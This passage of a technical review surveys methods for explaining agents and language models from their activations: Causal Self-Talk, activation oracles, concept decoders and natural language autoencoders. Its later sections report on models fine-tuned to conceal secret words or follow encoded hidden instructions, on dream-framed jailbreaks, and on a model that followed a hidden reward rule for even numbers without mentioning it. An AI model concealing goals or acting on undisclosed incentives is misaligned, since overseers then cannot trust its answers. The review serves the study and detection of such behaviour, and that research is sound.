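Zhang and colleagues also tested CausalXRL with the original state features and the agent's action as variables. An arrow from a feature to the action is a claim about the agent's decision rule. Ignorability can hold exactly here, because a fixed agent without memory is affected only by its observation. If the graph includes the whole observation, a feature and the action can't have a hidden common cause.

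They recorded 200 episodes of trained agents playing and measured how often each method predicted the agent's action. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Environment | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

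CausalXRL does best in three of the four environments, but the causal graph may not be the reason. Its predictions come from BART, which sums many trees and often predicts better than a single tree. The paper does not compare CausalXRL with a BART model that uses all the features and no graph. CausalXRL's predictions also use some variables that are not causes in the graph, so the results don't show that the causes alone are enough for prediction.

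The test also left out every state where the local graph had no arrow into the action, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. Even accurate prediction would not establish causation, since a feature the agent ignores, like the red light that always appears with a car, can still predict its action.

For the structure of the graph, Zhang and colleagues report only how quickly it was built, not how many of its arrows were correct. On MicroRTS-Lite, CausalXRL took 0.5 seconds, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for FCI and PC, two standard methods based on independence tests. One could measure correctness by testing on a known structure, as Yu and colleagues did. In CartPole the equations of motion are known, so Zhang and colleagues could have checked at least the arrows between physical variables.

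### Eight strategy players

The expert study had eight participants, each with more than seven years of experience with strategy games. They predicted what would happen a few steps after a given MicroRTS state, once with a local causal graph and once without it. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier states and see SHAP values for the features. All eight participants answered correctly with the graph, and four did without it.

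If each player answered one question in each condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. Chance alone would produce a four-to-zero split, in either direction, one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues say the study was too small for statistical conclusions and present it as exploratory.

The form of the questions may also have helped. One asked how the agent would counter the enemy's Heavies, and the options included building a barracks and then more Ranged units, which is the kind of chain a local graph displays. The result shows that players could read the graphs and that the graphs were right about these cases, but not whether players had learned enough about the agent to predict its moves without a graph.

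Participants rated the local graphs 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agent, and the global graph 4.50. The global graph scored only 3.75 for containing enough information, perhaps because its arrows did not show how strong each link was. The loop between blue Heavies and Ranged units at first confused one player, who accepted it as a trade-off in production after the experimenter explained it.

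## Causal Self-Talk and activation readers: explaining from internal state

CausalXRL's graphs use unit counts, which anyone with replays can obtain. But an agent with a memory may act on something it saw a hundred steps ago, and neither the replay nor the current frame shows this directly. An explainer with access to the agent's activations can read the memory itself. Such an explainer is usually a decoder, a network that takes the agent's internal state and outputs a label or a sentence, such as "the light is red".

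### Information present and information used

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, object that a decoder shows that the agent's state contains some information, but not whether the agent uses it to choose an action.

Suppose a driving agent has one internal unit that is 1 when there is a car ahead and another that is 1 when the light is red. It brakes whenever the car unit is 1, and nothing in the network depends on the light unit. We train a decoder to report the colour of the light, and it learns to read the light unit perfectly. When the agent stops behind a car at a red light, the decoder outputs "the light is red", which is true and sounds like the reason. Overwriting the units shows that it isn't:

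| Car unit | Light unit | Agent | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | brakes | "the light is red" |
| 1 | 0 (overwritten) | brakes | "the light is not red" |
| 0 (overwritten) | 1 | drives on | "the light is red" |

Training the decoder to predict the agent's action instead wouldn't solve the problem. If cars and red lights always appear together in the recordings, the decoder could still attribute the action to the light, as FastSHAP's surrogate does.

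Roy and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is correlationally faithful if the agent's behaviour is consistent with it. It is causally faithful if changing the explanation changes the behaviour to match. An ordinary decoder can't be causally faithful, because its output doesn't affect what the agent does.

### Feeding the message back to the agent

Roy and colleagues set five requirements for an explanation system: its explanations should be faithful and in terms that people understand, and its method should allow many forms of explanation, scale to networks of any size, and interfere with the agent as little as possible. They argue that decoders meet every requirement except faithfulness.

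The obvious fix is to give the agent the decoder's message as an extra input. Write $m_t$ for the agent's memory at step $t$, $z_t$ for the message decoded from it, $x_{t+1}$ for the next observation and $f$ for the function that updates the memory:

$$m_{t+1}=f\big([x_{t+1},z_t],\,m_t\big).$$

This barely helps. The message comes from $m_t$, so the agent already has the information and can ignore the message.

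Causal Self-Talk (CST) makes the message useful by taking away part of the memory. During training, it replaces the current memory with an older one from the same episode, $m_{t'}$, but still delivers the current message:

$$m_{t+1}^{(t\leftarrow t')}=f\big([x_{t+1},z_t],\,m_{t'}\big).$$

The old memory lacks everything that happened after step $t'$, so the agent can get that information only from the message and the new observation. Roy and colleagues tried three training targets. CST-RL lets the agent continue playing with the old memory and trains it on the reward it collects. CST-MR trains it to reconstruct the memory it would otherwise have had, by minimising $\lVert m_{t+1}^{(t\leftarrow t')}-m_{t+1}\rVert^2$. CST-PD trains it to act over the following steps as it would have acted with its full memory. CST-MR and CST-PD can use recorded play, while CST-RL requires the agent to keep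 playing after each replacement.

### Four ducks and a wiped memory

The test environment, DaxDucks, is a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains an identical duck with a nonsense name, such as "dax" or "gavagai", which the agent can read only by entering the room and looking at the duck. The agent gets an instruction to collect one duck by name, then returns to the centre for the next instruction. The names have a 10% chance of being shuffled before each new instruction, so a good agent has to remember which duck is where and notice when this changes. The message gives the room for each of the four names as labels or, in a second version, the room of the wanted duck as a sentence.

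To measure causal faithfulness, Roy and colleagues injected a message that placed the wanted duck in a random room and checked whether the agent went there next. When messages were labels, the injection had no effect with the ordinary decoder, a tiny effect when the decoder's message was fed back, and a large effect with all three versions of CST. Correlational faithfulness was about the same for every method, so it alone wouldn't have shown this difference. When messages were sentences, CST-RL did best and CST-PD did moderately well, while CST-MR either had little effect or disrupted the agent's learning. Injecting true locations also helped agents earn reward when the names were shuffled before every instruction.

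Every injected message came with a memory reset, which limits what these results show. Roy and colleagues trained CST only with the memory from the start of the episode, so the agent had to return to that memory for the message to work properly. The test therefore shows what the agent does when the message is its only source of information about the ducks. In normal play it also has its memory, and either may be enough on its own. We don't know what it would do if the two conflicted. The test does support the claim that the message can guide the agent when its memory is gone, much as a TSCI mask can preserve an action when the rest of the screen is black.

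The decoder also trains on the true locations of the ducks, which may differ from the locations the agent acts on. For example, the agent's memory might contain evidence of a shuffle, but its policy might ignore that evidence. The decoder could then report the right room while the agent walked to the wrong one.

CST-RL worked best, but Roy and colleagues warn that this may depend on the task. In DaxDucks, an accurate message is also the most useful one for earning reward, which won't be true of every task. They consider CST-PD attractive because it directly targets the agent's existing behaviour. They also concede that in a more complex environment, a message couldn't hold enough to replace the whole memory.

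CST's main drawback for this report is that it trains the agent. Roy and colleagues suggest training only the memory update function or fine-tuning a finished agent, but either would still produce a different agent. A fixed agent has no input for messages and hasn't been trained to respond to them. But if its owner allows access to its activations, one can overwrite its internal state during a single run without changing its weights. It is hard to know which change to the state corresponds to a given change in the explanation.

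### A second model that answers questions

A language model can be treated as an agent whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or part of a word). At every token, each layer produces a vector of activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a second language model to read these vectors and answer questions about them in ordinary English.

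Pan and colleagues gave the explained model an instruction, such as to adopt a certain persona, and recorded its activations. Another language model wrote the instructions and matching questions and answers. In some of the 16,732 training items, the decoder didn't receive the activations from the instruction itself, so it had to find traces of the instruction in those from the later conversation. The explained model doesn't change while the decoder reads its activations. They also use the decoder to control the model's behaviour, but this changes the model's weights.

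In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained on far more data, about a million examples totaling 65 million tokens. They combined the LatentQA items, yes-or-no questions from seven classification tasks (such as whether a film review is positive), and a task in which the oracle predicts the text just before or after the tokens whose activations it receives. The last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

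Each oracle is a copy of the explained model with a small set of additional trained weights. It receives a question along with placeholder tokens, and the activations enter at the placeholders. With $h_i$ for the oracle's own activation at placeholder $i$ and $v_i$ for the vector from the explained model, the oracle continues from

$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

This gives every injected vector the same length relative to the oracle's own activation, so one oracle can handle activations from different layers. But it also discards the original length. If someone injects the difference between two models' activations, a tiny difference will look the same size as a large one.

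Training an oracle took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. No slower method computes the correct answer to an arbitrary question about activations, so an oracle, unlike FastSHAP, has no obvious break-even count or measurable amortisation gap. Researchers can check its answers only when they know what the activations should contain.

### Reading models the oracle hasn't seen

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracles on fine-tuned models with planted secrets. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models.

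In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. In a second, a model followed instructions hidden in an encoded string. In a third, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food, and the prompt contained only a name, so the right answer was not in the text.

| What the oracle had to find | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
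| Secret word | 21% | 4%, best earlier method using internals |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52%, best earlier method using internals |
| Facts about invented people, open models | about 14% | about 5%, same model without oracle training |

These results show that an oracle can recover some information that isn't in the text and that it never saw in training. This is much wider reuse than TSCI allows, since TSCI needed a new explainer when just part of the screen was blanked out. But the oracle's accuracy is low, while the fine-tuned models themselves could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this knowledge seemed fragile and so may not have been clearly represented in the activations, since the models did little better than chance on reworded yes-or-no questions. Claude Haiku 3.5's oracle reached 35%, but the larger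 training set made no clear difference to its accuracy.

The oracles matched or beat the best methods that only query the model on two of the three secret-keeping tasks, but querying did better on the third. The best querying method was simply to have the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". Querying is therefore still worth trying first, even with access to activations.

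### Where invented answers come from

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. *LatentQA*'s questions may encourage this. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that training on them can reward guessing, because the activations often don't contain the answer. It instead splits a model's written reasoning in two and asks about the second part using activations from the first. The aim is to make the questions answerable from the model's state but not from the nearby words.

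An oracle may also reach a correct answer by reconstructing the nearby text from the activations and then working out the answer itself. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related distinction between an explanation that draws on the explained model's processing and one that draws on the explainer's own. In the driving example, suppose the state contains a stationary car and a pedestrian crossing, but nothing about the light. A decoder with enough general knowledge could infer from the scene that the light is red, and its answer might be true even though the agent had no information about the light.

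In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. When asked about a response to a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They note that their simple training recipe, which used one narrow set of questions, probably made these problems worse.

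A confidence measure could help users decide which answers to distrust. Torrielli (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five such measures on the secret-word task with four oracles. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure was agreement among twenty sampled answers. A rescaled probability of a single answer did about as well with only one generation, but it needed some labelled examples for calibration. These measures estimate whether an answer is correct, so a confident answer may still describe information that the model doesn't use.

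An oracle's failure to mention something doesn't show that the model has no information about it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

### Concepts that a reader can inspect

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes the answers easier to check by limiting what the decoder receives. An encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each a direction in the model's activations, and passes only the 16 most active at each token to the decoder. The decoder receives these concepts instead of the activations, and the encoder selects them without access to the question. Both train on web text by predicting the words that follow a passage. The decoder then trains on questions about what the model assumes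 about its user, such as whether the user is married.

The explained model, Llama-3.1-8B, stays unchanged. Huang and colleagues held questions about users' age and gender out of the question training, and the decoder did about as well on them as a LatentQA decoder that could read the full activations. One type of jailbreak, a prompt that tricks the model into giving dangerous instructions, presents the instructions as a dream. The decoder recognised the harmful request in 50% of these cases, while the other methods all stayed below 30%. But the concept limit sometimes hides information, and on another jailbreak, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success.

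When Llama declines a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal or formal contexts.

Huang and colleagues count this as independent support, because a separate process generated the descriptions. It does support the claim that the activations contain something about law. But the decoder reads the same concepts that the descriptions are about, so the agreement is weak evidence about why the model refused. A request for bomb-making instructions could easily activate legal concepts even if the model refuses for another reason. The question also suggested self-concern as one of two possible answers. Huang and colleagues say it is hard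 to test directly why a refusal occurred, but one could at least suppress the legal concept and see whether refusals became less frequent.

Such evidence exists for a simpler mistake: Llama sometimes says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error. That intervention shows that the model was using date information, which the decoder's answers alone could not show.

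### Turning an explanation back into activations

A natural language autoencoder, the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced at the AI company Anthropic in May 2026, provides the missing link from words to internal states. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation $R(z)$. Training minimises

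$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2 .$$

Nobody has to supply questions or correct answers, and the explained model stays fixed. Both networks are first trained on summaries of the preceding text written by the language model Claude. Without this initial training, the verbaliser produced nonsense. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

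This objective doesn't require the explanations to be true or readable. Since the two networks train together, they could develop a private code, the same problem REAL-X was designed to avoid between selectors and predictors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the explanations' ordinary meaning. But the explanations also contained many false claims about the input text, and further training didn't make these less frequent. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true.

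A text can also identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites an early version of the method whose explanations could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear classifiers still classified the same activations more accurately.

On the other hand, these explanations can reveal things that the model fails to report. One test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used English essays by writers with nine different native languages. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B identified attributes such as native language more accurately from explanations of its activations than from the text itself. Its activations therefore contained information about the writer's native language. That information might help the model predict a writer's next grammatical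 mistake, or it might have no effect on the output, and we can't tell which by reading it.

A verbaliser can be reused on fine-tuned models to some extent. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an unchanged verbaliser named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions in models trained to conceal it. Its explanations of identical text differed across three models with different secrets, so it was not only reconstructing the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned models, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model.

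### Testing an explanation by editing it

The reconstructor makes it possible to test a fixed model in roughly the way that CST tests a trained agent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit an explanation, convert both versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's state while it runs:

$$\Delta=R(z_{\text{edited}})-R(z_{\text{original}}),\qquad h\ \to\ h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

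The strength $\alpha$ is the experimenter's choice. The model's weights don't change, and without the edit it behaves as before.

In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese, then used the edit to steer the model. When the steering was strong enough, the most common endings became "mouse" and "house", but it worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd. This is weaker evidence of a plan than it looks, because adding a direction built from the word "mouse" may simply make that word more likely.

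A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but a rule in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the rule, it always gave an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, and the model gave odd numbers more often than after a push of the same kind in a random direction. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word.

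The second result is convincing mainly because the two interventions agree. Removing the rule from the prompt shows that the model was using it, and the edit shows that changing the corresponding part of the model's state also changes the answer. The edit alone wouldn't show that the model was using the rule, because a strong edit can introduce a consideration that the model wasn't using before. A random direction is also a weak control, and edits to unrelated parts of the explanation would be a better one.

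A failed edit would be just as hard to interpret. The model may store the same information at several tokens, so changing one copy makes no difference, as with the car and the red light. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that when the rhyme didn't change, the plan may have been spread over several tokens or mattered more at another layer.

Researchers have also intervened on activations to check whether the explainer detects the change. Huang and colleagues added concepts to Llama's activations and found that their decoder named them much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed Opus 4.6's activations towards or away from the idea that it was being tested. On all six evaluations, the explanations mentioned testing more often after a push towards that idea and less often after a push away from it. These experiments show that the explanations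 track the model's state, whereas editing an explanation tests whether that state affects behaviour.

| Method | What the researchers changed | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Self-Talk | message, after a memory reset | agent often went to the named room | use |
| Predictive Concept Decoders | added a concept to the state | decoder often named it | presence |
| Natural language autoencoders | pushed the state towards "this is a test" | explanations mentioned testing more often | presence |
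| Natural language autoencoders | "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation | rhyme changed about half the time | use |
| Natural language autoencoders | "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation | more odd numbers | use |

The main *Activation Oracles* experiments don't include a test of either kind, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their question-and-answer approach loses the ability to verify hypotheses through targeted interventions. Researchers could add such a test without retraining the oracle. If the oracle names a secret word, they could find the direction for that word by comparing activations on texts with and without it, remove that direction while the model runs, and see whether the model's hints change.
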